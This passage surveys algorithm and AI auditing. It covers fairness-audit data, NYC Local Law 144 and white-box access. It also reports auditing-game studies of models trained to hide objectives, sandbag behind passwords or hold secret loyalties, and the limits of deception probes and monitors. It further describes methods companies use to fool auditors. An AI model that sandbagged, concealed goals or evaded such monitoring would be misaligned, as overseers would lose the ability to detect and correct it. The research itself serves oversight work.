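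The researchers used public data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 low-income residents of New York State. Acting as the company, they trained one model to predict who would reoffend and another to predict who had public health insurance. They then acted as the auditor and measured racial disparities in the 30% of records they had held back. They repeated this with 100 random splits of the data to establish a baseline range of disparities that an auditor with complete data would find. Both models had fairly small disparities, so the researchers also made a high-disparity version of each case by changing people's recorded race.

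They then reduced the quality of the auditor's data and counted how often the new estimates fell within the baseline range. The table gives averages over both datasets, both levels of disparity and three fairness measures.

| What the auditor received | Estimates within the baseline range |
|---|---|
| Group totals with light noise (ε = 0.10) | 95% |
| Group totals with heavier noise (ε = 0.05) | 84% |
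| A random 30% of the individual records | 68% |
| A random 3% of the individual records | 22% |
| Records lacking one of the model's 18 inputs | 60% |
| Records lacking six of the 18 inputs | 26% |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% |
| Records with 5% of key values missing for that group | 37% |
| Synthetic records | 4% to 9%, depending on the software |

The noise in the first two rows comes from differential privacy, which randomly changes published numbers so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. A smaller ε gives more privacy. In the version that Zaccour and colleagues used, the average change to each count is 1 / ε people. With ε = 0.5, the count of 200 people selected from group B would typically become 198 or 202, which moves the selection rate by 0.4 percentage points. With ε = 0.05, the typical error would be 20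 people, or 4 percentage points. The same noise distorts results more in a small dataset. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.10, 18% of estimates fell within the baseline range.

Synthetic records describe artificial people, generated by software that learns the patterns in real data. These records performed worst. In the high-disparity cases, almost no estimates fell within the baseline range, and every program understated the disparity. One program, PrivBayes, produced data in which the model appeared to treat people equally, no matter how biased it was.

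An estimate outside the baseline range can still lead to the right conclusion, so the researchers also looked for wrong conclusions. In one case with a true gap of seven percentage points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people pointed to bias against the wrong group, as did 25% of samples of 500. An auditor of one fixed model should get fewer reversed results, because sampling error alone would reverse the result about 1% of the time with 1,000 people and 5% with 500. The simulation's rates are probably higher because it also retrained the model and resampled the data.

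Missing inputs are a problem only if the auditor has to rerun the model. If the company supplies the model's original predictions, the auditor can calculate the disparity without the inputs. An auditor with neither the predictions nor access to the model can train a copy, as McConvey and colleagues did. This worked about as well for a given number of audited records, but training the copy used most of the data. In the parole case, the auditor would have needed about 160% more data than the baseline audit to get 90% of estimates within the baseline audit's range.

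Zaccour and colleagues recommend that organisations publish, at minimum, group totals protected by differential privacy. Auditors should also get real individual-level data, because totals can't show why a disparity exists or how it affects a group that nobody tabulated. The researchers advise against any use of synthetic data in fairness audits. A companion article, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025), suggests secure environments in which auditors analyse the records remotely without taking a copy.

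They also argue that people should take a worrying disparity seriously even if the data are incomplete, because incomplete data usually hide disparities. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but in their own results, the audit found a false disparity when a model treated both groups alike and values were missing mainly for the disadvantaged group.

### New York City's compulsory statistics

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish such statistics. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

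The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor uses the same calculation as for the screener. For a tool that scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

An impact ratio based on the median score can miss a disparity among the applicants an employer interviews. If half of each group scores above the median, the ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 of the 1,000 applicants, and 70 of them are from A and 30 from B, the ratio among interviewees is 30 / 70, or 0.43.

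Local Law 144 doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't require error rates, so nobody has to find out whether the rejected applicants were qualified. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio below 0.8 and keep using the tool. US agencies generally treat a ratio that low as a sign of possible discrimination, under a guideline known as the four-fifths rule.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central list and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although by one industry estimate more than 98% use software to track applicants.

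This doesn't prove that the other companies broke the law. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law, has an exempt tool or uses no tool at all, a problem that gives *Null Compliance* (2024) its title.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In 54%, at least one was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rules require. Auditors evidently disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

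**Missing demographic data.** In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. In several, this was true of most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could affect a group's selection rate. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and the group of x other applicants is unknown, its selection rate could be anywhere from s / (n + x) to (s + x) / (n + x).

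In the screener example, suppose another 100 applicants had not stated their group. If all of them belonged to B, its selection rate could be as low as 200 / 600 (33%), if none were selected, or as high as 300 / 600 (50%), if all were. With A's rate still at 50%, B's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, an assumption they acknowledge is extreme. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

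**Pooled data.** An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose a large employer has 900 applicants from each group and selects half of each, while a small one has 100 from each group and selects 50 from A and 20 from B. The small employer's impact ratio is 0.4, but the pooled ratio is 470 / 500, or 0.94. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit it posted. Several employers posted partly identical results for tools made by HireVue, probably because the audits shared an underlying analysis.

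An auditor may also use test data if there are too few real records. About one in six reports did so. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results did not measure how the tool treats them.

Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 auditors and other experts about how such audits come about. The law applies to employers, but the firms that sell the tools often hold the data, and some resisted sharing it or cited nondisclosure agreements. The city gave little guidance on which records to choose. One auditor said a dishonest colleague could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". Some clients had not recorded ethnicity or gender and believed this meant their tools couldn't be biased. The interviews explain the problems behind the gaps that Gerchick and colleagues saw in the published tables, but 16 people are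 too few to show how common the practices are.

### Enforcement through 2026

Employers who break the law risk fines of $500 to $1,500 a day, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025. That December, the New York State Comptroller audited the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which is responsible for the law, and called its enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). According to the Comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the agency had particular trouble finding violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

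*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an article on a software vendor's blog, reports that the agency enforcing the law reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 in the same group. The agency had received only two complaints. Operators correctly directed three of the 12 test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaints line.

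Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts audits under the law and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The New York City Council also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

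By November 2026 the agency had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a division for data analysis. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. These changes make penalties more likely, but they are not evidence that the agency has begun to impose them under Local Law 144.

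### When nobody has recorded the group

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. When that information is missing, some auditors infer it, usually from names. Local Law 144's rules prohibit this, but Groves and colleagues heard that it still happens. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half the US population is.

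Errors in these guesses tend to make disparities look smaller. Suppose an auditor guesses the groups of the screener's 1,000 applicants and assigns 20% of each group to the other. The apparent selection rate for A would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40%, or 48%, and the rate for B would be 42%. The gap would shrink from ten points to six, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.8 to 0.875. This calculation assumes that the errors are unrelated to the decisions. If the screener favours applicants from B whose names resemble those common in A, the distortion could be larger or smaller.

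Privacy law is one reason the data are missing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data on ethnicity and health, and requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary. Zaccour and colleagues point out that the same principle requires data to be "adequate" for their purpose. They argue that it should not prevent an audit any more than it prevents a company from training a model. This argument is useful against a company that has the data and won't share them, but less useful if the company never asked applicants for their ethnicity.

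Auditors can instead look for disparities without using data on protected groups. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes an audit of an algorithm used by DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, with an "unsupervised bias detection tool". Such a tool sorts people into clusters with similar recorded characteristics and looks for clusters that the algorithm treats unusually. An auditor can use a cluster to find a possible problem, such as a high rejection rate among applicants from certain postcodes, but still needs other evidence to determine whether the cluster coincides with ethnicity.

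Another option is to have a trusted third party, such as a regulator or a nonprofit, hold the sensitive data. Applicants to the screener could give this body their ethnicity under a code number. The employer would send it the decision for each code number, and the auditor would receive only the totals for each group. Neither the employer nor the auditor would learn any individual's ethnicity. Secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods, could produce similar totals without any one organisation holding all the data. Auditors have used a related arrangement at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion, where they queried the companies' data and received totals protected by differential privacy.

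All these arrangements work worse for small groups. If a group has only 20 applicants, noise that changes a count by two people moves its selection rate by ten percentage points. Zaccour and colleagues estimate that auditors need at least several hundred records per group even when the data are otherwise perfect. Few employers will have that many records for a group such as Native Hawaiian women, and Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

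## Examining the model's internals

Records of past decisions can show that the screener rejects too many qualified people from group B, but not what in its neural network causes this. An auditor with white-box access can investigate the cause directly by examining the network's weights and its activations and gradients for any input. The auditor can usually also alter a copy of the network.

### What an auditor can do with the weights

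**Searching for failures.** Suppose the screener reads 200 numerical fields, and the auditor wants to know which small changes would turn an applicant's pass into a rejection. An auditor who can only submit applications and see their scores has to change one field at a time, which takes 201 queries per applicant, including one for the original application. An auditor with access to the model's gradient can get the same information for all 200 fields from one pass back through the network. If the gradient for "months out of work" is −0.02, one more month lowers the score by about 0.02. The auditor can change the fields that matter most, recalculate the gradient, and repeat until the decision flips.

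Text is harder to search this way because words can't be changed by small amounts, so researchers use gradients to suggest substitutions and then test them. An auditor can also alter the activations in the middle of the network instead of looking for an input with the same effect. Casper and colleagues recommend this for failures that ordinary inputs seldom trigger. But some altered activations may not correspond to any possible input, so the auditor still has to find out whether the failure could happen in use.

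**Training probes.** A probe is a small model that predicts some property from another model's activations. To train one on the screener, the auditor feeds it applications from people whose group is known and records the activations h₁, h₂, …. A computer then finds weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant b that make the sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b high for group A and low for group B. If the probe also works on new applications without names, the activations contain enough information to infer the group, perhaps from postcodes or schools. This doesn't prove that the screener uses the information. To test that, the auditor can edit the activations to remove the pattern the probe relies on and see whether the screener's decisions change.

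A failed probe can also be informative. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no probe can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that failure is stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of sample conversations would be. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a more complex probe might succeed.

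**Interpreting features.** Single activations rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses them using a few active "features" from a large set. Many of these features respond to a recognisable subject, such as legal text. Researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A newer tool, the activation oracle, is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Auditors can also use steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

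Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that refuses may still be able to carry them out. To check, the auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few examples of the task and tests the copy. If the original refused every request and the copy gives expert answers after ten examples, the original must already have had most of the knowledge, because ten examples can't teach much. After ten thousand examples, the auditor couldn't tell whether the training had revealed the ability or taught it.

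### The argument that queries are not enough

Casper and colleagues start from the fact that a model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all. Testing can reveal failures, but an auditor who finds none has learned only about the inputs they thought to try. Random queries can rule out only fairly common failures. Millions of them could miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

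An outside auditor who can only query a product also can't test its components separately. If a chatbot declines to help with a crime, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. This matters because the filter would offer no protection if someone stole the model's weights. Asking the model why it made a decision helps little, because language models' explanations often differ from what drove their decisions. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

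Auditors also benefit from outside-the-box access, which includes access to code, training data and internal test results. An auditor who reads the screener's code may learn in an hour that it calculates months out of work, a fact that could take thousands of queries to infer. Developers' code and settings can also save auditors weeks of preparation for fine-tuning. Internal test results show which problems the company has already looked for. Researchers with access to widely used training datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked, and nobody could have traced a model's faults to that material by querying the model.

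Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can do harm by creating unearned trust, and they want every audit report to state what access the auditors had. They accept that deep access alone does not make an audit rigorous.

Part of the case for white-box access is true by definition, because white-box access includes black-box access and so can only add to what an auditor is able to do. Whether auditors with limited time find more with it is an empirical question. In 2024 there was little direct evidence because, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading AI systems had been given only black-box access and some limited documentation.

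### Auditing games

Researchers have since tested auditors with auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another group tries to find it. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can score the result.

In the best-known auditing game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues described in 2025, four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in the system that rewards models during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective and that the fourth, which could use only the public interface, did not.

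This result fits the argument for deeper access, but it comes from only four teams. If one team had failed for reasons unrelated to access, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The teams may also have differed in skill, and all of them examined the same model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game that was harder for the auditors. It studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two performed badly on some tests unless the input included a secret password or used an unusual format, and the other three were harmless. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

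A "blue team" of similar size received the weights and had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. In this phase it could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, but could not train the models or use gradients. It classified one of the five models correctly, fewer than coin tosses would on average. It reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. Probes correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team did not trust them.

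The blue team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question greatly improved its scores and exposed it as a sandbagger. The team ran out of time to try this on every model and test, and finished with two of the five models correctly classified. The researchers later found that training on one example was enough to restore the full abilities of both sandbaggers.

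Fine-tuning has some of the clearest experimental support of any white-box method. But it also raised the scores of some harmless models, so a higher score does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This does not matter to an auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because the score after fine-tuning measures that whether or not the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model with an artificial password may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags on its own.

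### Larger tests with automated auditors

Human teams can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. They trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

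| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus a tool that has the model continue raw text in many varied ways | 58.0% |
| Chat plus a tool that has the model write the *user's* messages | 53.2% |
| Chat plus a tool that fixes the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models trained hardest not to confess. Steering towards honesty lowered it most, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

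This contradicts the idea that more access always helps in practice. An auditor can ignore a useless tool only after recognising that it is useless. In one case, a sparse autoencoder helped the agent discover a bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, compared with one of 16 with chat alone. But with each of two of the black-box tools, the agent found the same bias in 15 runs. A more capable agent might make better use of the white-box tools.

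The best black-box tools also require more access than the public interface provides. To set the opening of a reply or have a model write the user's messages, an auditor must control the raw text that enters the model, and ordinary chat products don't allow this. Auditors therefore need either a company's cooperation or a model whose weights are public.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that secretly favour a particular party under specific conditions. Five black-box techniques detected none of these models, even when the auditors knew the triggering conditions. Detection rose only modestly when the auditors instead knew which party the model favoured. These results support the claim that queries can miss serious faults, but they don't show that white-box methods would find them.

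A planted flaw may also be easier to see inside a model than one that arises on its own. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the results of interpretability methods depend strongly on how researchers trained the test model. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues instead looked for odd behaviour that models already had. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B usually misstated the range of a short function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". The error nearly vanished when the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

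They then asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change such a behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a third tool that describes activations in words did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The agent could only read activations, so the experiment did not test steering. An auditor who suspects that the screener penalises career breaks would do better to run a paired test, which requires no access to the weights.

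### Lie detectors

An auditor who could tell when a model was lying could ask it about its goals, so researchers have put much effort into probes for deception. In a common method, they show a model about 200 simple statements of fact, once with an instruction to act as an honest person and once with an instruction to act as a deceptive one. The statement is the same both times, so any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. They train the probe to recognise from the activations which instruction the model received.

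Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies. With the usual instructions, the average AUROC was 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.98 on one set, in which the model followed an explicit request to lie, but 0.37 on another, in which models lied under pressure about facts they knew. A score of 0.37 means that the probe tended to rate honest replies as more deceptive than the lies.

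Choosing the best instructions for each collection raised the average to 0.80, but the researchers chose them after seeing the results, which an auditor could not do. Probes trained on examples from the collection they were tested on scored at least 0.99 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore usually contain enough information to separate the two kinds of reply, though some of these probes may have learned quirks of the collection. Building a probe is harder when the auditor has no examples of the kind of lie it should detect.

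Two other 2025 projects reached similarly cautious conclusions. Parrack and colleagues found that adding probes to deception monitors that otherwise read only a model's text improved detection only slightly. The probes also flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench, a large benchmark of honest and deceptive replies, and found that existing detectors failed on some kinds of lie.

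Newer probes perform much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood and trained more complex probes that combine information from several layers of the network. They tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a second task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agents' actions. The practical difference was larger at thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1% of innocent steps, where one probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of one agent's illicit steps than a separate AI monitor did.

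The comparison favoured the probes in one respect, because the monitors could not read the agents' written reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this condition because they expect written reasoning to become less reliable as evidence. They also set the thresholds using the test data, so detection rates may be lower in a new setting.

They then examined eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. A reader cannot identify these lies from the transcript, since the same denial is true for one model and false for another. The most complex probe had a median AUROC of 0.91. They also scored 0.91 by asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. An auditor with grey-box access to output probabilities could have done as well on these models as one with access to the weights.

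Researchers also can't easily tell whether a test model is really lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) presents evidence that models trained to deceive may not hold the beliefs they are supposedly lying about. The probe scored lowest, 0.63, on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. The score rose to 0.93 when the researchers showed the model an example of the underperformance before asking about it. This suggests that the model had not connected the question with its own behaviour, in which case its first denial was not really a lie.

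### Why companies resist

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without paying to develop it, and can often remove its safeguards with a little further training. More limited access also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues point out that a skilled evaluator can work out details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities. Evaluators often need a version without safety training, which one of them could misuse to help with a cyberattack. Training data may contain trade secrets or personal information, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how between them. Supervising visiting evaluators also takes staff time.

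Companies also have less respectable motives for resisting deeper audits, which are more likely to find something embarrassing or unlawful. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They add that auditors may be less of a risk to trade secrets than employees, whom rival developers regularly recruit.

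The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- **Level 1:** black-box access, including versions without safety training, and basic information about the model.
- **Level 2:** fine-tuning, output probabilities and a detailed account of the company's own tests.
- **Level 3:** full access to activations and gradients, a breakdown of the training data and complete internal reports.

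Evaluators get at least 20 working days at the first two levels and longer at the third. In practice, two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 clearly feasible for companies. They wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models. Most of the evidence for white-box methods therefore comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

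### Ways to give access without giving away the model

| Arrangement | Analyses it permits | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site access | Potentially everything, including fine-tuning and reading source code | Routine in other industries, without settled rules in AI |
| Restricted research interface | Whatever the company builds in, from output probabilities and fine-tuning to gradients and probes | Simple versions exist; flexible and secure ones are still a research problem |
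| Secure enclave | Any program that both sides have agreed to run | Usable, but cumbersome for large models |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Fixed checks, such as a score on a given test | Too inefficient for routine use on large models |

On-site access needs the least new technology. The auditor works on the company's machines, and the weights stay in the building. More than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities on similar terms. Confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and logs of everything the auditor opens further reduce the risk of leaks. Being on site does not guarantee access to the model, as researchers found when they investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's offices.

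With a research interface, the auditor sends instructions remotely and the company's computers carry them out. OpenAI has long let customers fine-tune some models this way. To let auditors do more, the company has to decide which results are safe to return, because even harmless-looking numbers can reveal the weights. If the interface shows that an activation is 2 and that its product with a weight is 1.4, the weight must be 0.7. One proposal is to give auditors a mock model for developing their tests, which the company then runs on the real model.

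A secure enclave is an isolated area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into. The company supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the analysis, and only the agreed results leave the enclave. The enclave also protects the auditor's methods, since developers can train a model to evade a probe they know about. Charnock and colleagues note that current arrangements require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

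A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The screener's developer could publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, run the auditor's 1,000 test applications, and return the decisions with a proof that the fingerprinted model made them. If the developer later attached the same kind of proof to decisions about real applicants, the auditor would know that the tested model had made those too. But each proof covers only a calculation specified in advance, so an auditor who noticed something odd in the decisions would need another form of access to find out why.

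## How far model access, queries and computing power can replace one another

Companies are reluctant to let auditors see a model's internals, and may prefer to offer more queries or data. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested how far these can make up for missing access. They trained probes to carry out three audit tasks, varying the access, data and computing power, and measured how well each probe did.

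### Measuring the exchange

The researchers start with a task whose right answers they know, such as estimating the gap between two groups. They then train a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. Access determines the probe's inputs, which range from the model's outputs alone to the activations of its hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The probe's data are the queries it receives, and its computing power is the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, it has.

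They train and test a probe for every combination of the three resources, then draw curves through the combinations that give equal accuracy, like contour lines on a map. Suppose a probe with 100 queries and no access to hidden layers is as accurate as one with 50 queries and access to one hidden layer. An auditor who can't get access to the hidden layer could then ask for 50 more queries. But if probes without hidden-layer access never reach that accuracy, extra queries cannot replace the access.

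| | Fairness gaps | False answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| The probe's task | Estimate the gap between two groups | Tell whether an answer belongs to the query the auditor sent | Tell whether a reply is a lie |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
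| Parameters in each block of the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Measure of success | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

### Fairness gaps

The classifiers in the first task resemble very simple screeners. Each makes a yes-or-no decision from five numbers, one of which marks the applicant's group. During training, the researchers rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it, which produced a wide range of gaps between the groups. They trained the probes on 1,155 classifiers with known gaps and tested the probes on 253 others.

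For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. More access to the classifier reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. With 100 queries, a large probe was already quite accurate with access to only the classifier's decisions.

Access to the model's internals helps so little because the gap in selection rates depends only on the model's decisions. An auditor who had every decision could calculate it exactly without seeing the network. The main difficulty is having too few decisions. If a screener's true selection rates for two groups are 50% and 40%, comparing 500 applicants from each group instead of 50 reduces the average error in the estimated gap from about eight percentage points to 2.5. An auditor who reads the activations for the smaller sample may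 get some hints about how the screener would treat other applicants, but still won't have those decisions.

The benefit of a larger probe probably applies less widely, because the probe had to learn the formula for the gap from examples. In the main version of the experiment, its input for 100 queries was 5,450 numbers, most of them distances between pairs of queries and their answers. Some of the smallest probes had layers only one or two neurons wide. A real auditor would subtract one average from another, which takes almost no computing power.

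### Companies that falsify the evidence

The fairness task assumes that the company reports its model's decisions honestly. But a company that faces a fine has a reason to make its system look fairer than it is, a practice researchers call fairwashing. *Fairwashing* (2019) used the word for misleading explanations of a model's decisions, but the term now also covers misleading data and answers.

A company can mislead an auditor without altering any records. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) studies a company that publishes a selection of its real decisions as proof of fairness. The screener passes 50% of group A and 40% of group B, but the company behind it could publish 180 passes and 220 rejections from each group, making both selection rates appear to be 45%.

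An auditor might still notice that the published applicants from B are better qualified than applicants from B usually are. To avoid detection, Fukuchi and colleagues wrote an algorithm that picks records whose overall mix is as close as possible to that of the full data. In a simulation with 1,000 loan applicants and a gap of 20 percentage points, it chose 200 applicants with a gap below ten points. With a suitable share of approvals, statistical tests comparing this selection with the auditor's separate sample of 200 applicants flagged it only about 5% of the time, no more often than they would flag an honest selection. The method also worked on the COMPAS data and on US census records. Auditors can prevent this trick by drawing the sample themselves from the complete database.

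Companies can manipulate explanations too. A company may explain its model by giving the auditor a simpler one that imitates it, such as a short list of rules. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proved that if the real model is unfair, even an imitation made in good faith will generally understate the gap. If an imitation of the screener passes 90% of the applicants whom the screener passes and 5% of those it rejects, the imitation's gap will be (0.90 − 0.05) × 10, or 8.5 points instead of ten. An auditor therefore can't treat every understatement as fraud.

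Their test for fraud checks whether the imitation departs from the real model differently for different groups. An honest imitation should make similar mistakes for both groups, but a company hiding the screener's gap would have to make the imitation too generous to group B or too harsh on group A. The test limits cheating but does not rule it out. In one experiment on the COMPAS data, the real model had a gap of 21.4 points. With a lenient threshold, a company that knew about the test could present an imitation with no gap and go undetected. With a stricter threshold, the smallest gap it could show undetected was 10.7 points, half the real gap.

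Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that a misleading explanation a company builds for one group of complainants can also justify later unfair decisions about other people, and sometimes the decisions of other models.

### Detecting false answers

In their second task, Goyal and colleagues studied a company that answers the auditor's query with the result for a different input. For example, when the auditor submits an applicant whom the screener would reject, the company secretly runs a similar applicant who passes and returns that result, along with any internal values the auditor is entitled to see. The researchers chose substitutes that received the opposite decision with about the same confidence, so that the false answers would not stand out.

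With only the decisions as input, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. Each classifier followed its own random rule, so any applicant could plausibly have passed or been rejected. More queries to other classifiers therefore provided no information about what a given classifier should have decided.

Access to more than the classifier's decisions made detection possible. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, adding the classifier's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05. That layer is closest to the input, so it probably retains details of the substitute that later layers have lost. Once the probe had access to more than decisions, extra queries helped up to about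 100 per classifier. Larger probes rarely improved detection.

These gains bring the average AUROC to only about 0.69, which is too low to prove that any single answer is false. An auditor might do better by combining the evidence from many answers, but the experiment judged each answer separately. The result also depends on how carefully the company cheats. When the researchers picked substitutes only for their similarity to the original applicant, the substitutes tended to be borderline cases with unusually low confidence scores, so the raw score was enough to detect them almost perfectly.

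An auditor with a copy of the weights wouldn't need a probe for this, because they could run the query themselves. They would still have to verify that the copy is the model the company uses.

### Knowledge that can replace access

The auditor in that experiment knew nothing about which answers were correct. Real auditors often have some of this knowledge, and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines how much it helps. The auditor in this paper has a set of cases with known correct answers and checks how often the company's answers disagree with them. An unusually high error rate suggests that the company has changed some answers to look fair.

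The auditor must keep the cases secret, because a company that knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can choose answers that are both plausible and fair. A public dataset therefore gives no protection. Yan and Zhang's query-saving method has a related weakness, because the company can answer as a fair model from the known family would.

Even when the auditor's cases were secret, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups in experiments on employment records and photographs of celebrities. Suppose the auditor submits 500 applicants from each of two groups, A and B, and the screener passes 250 from A and 200 from B. The company can close this 10-point gap by changing 50 rejections in B to passes. This changes 5% of the 1,000 answers, so it raises the error rate by at most five percentage points. Honest models in the experiments disagreed with the known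 answers in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, so an increase of that size would be hard to recognise.

When the researchers increased the number of queries from 100 to 5,000, the unfairness that a company could hide shrank towards zero in the task of recognising whether a person in a photograph was smiling. Most models do this task well, so extra errors are easy to notice. In the other three cases, the company could still hide some unfairness however many queries the auditor used. The researchers assumed the worst case for the auditor, in which the company recognises the audit and sees every question before answering any.

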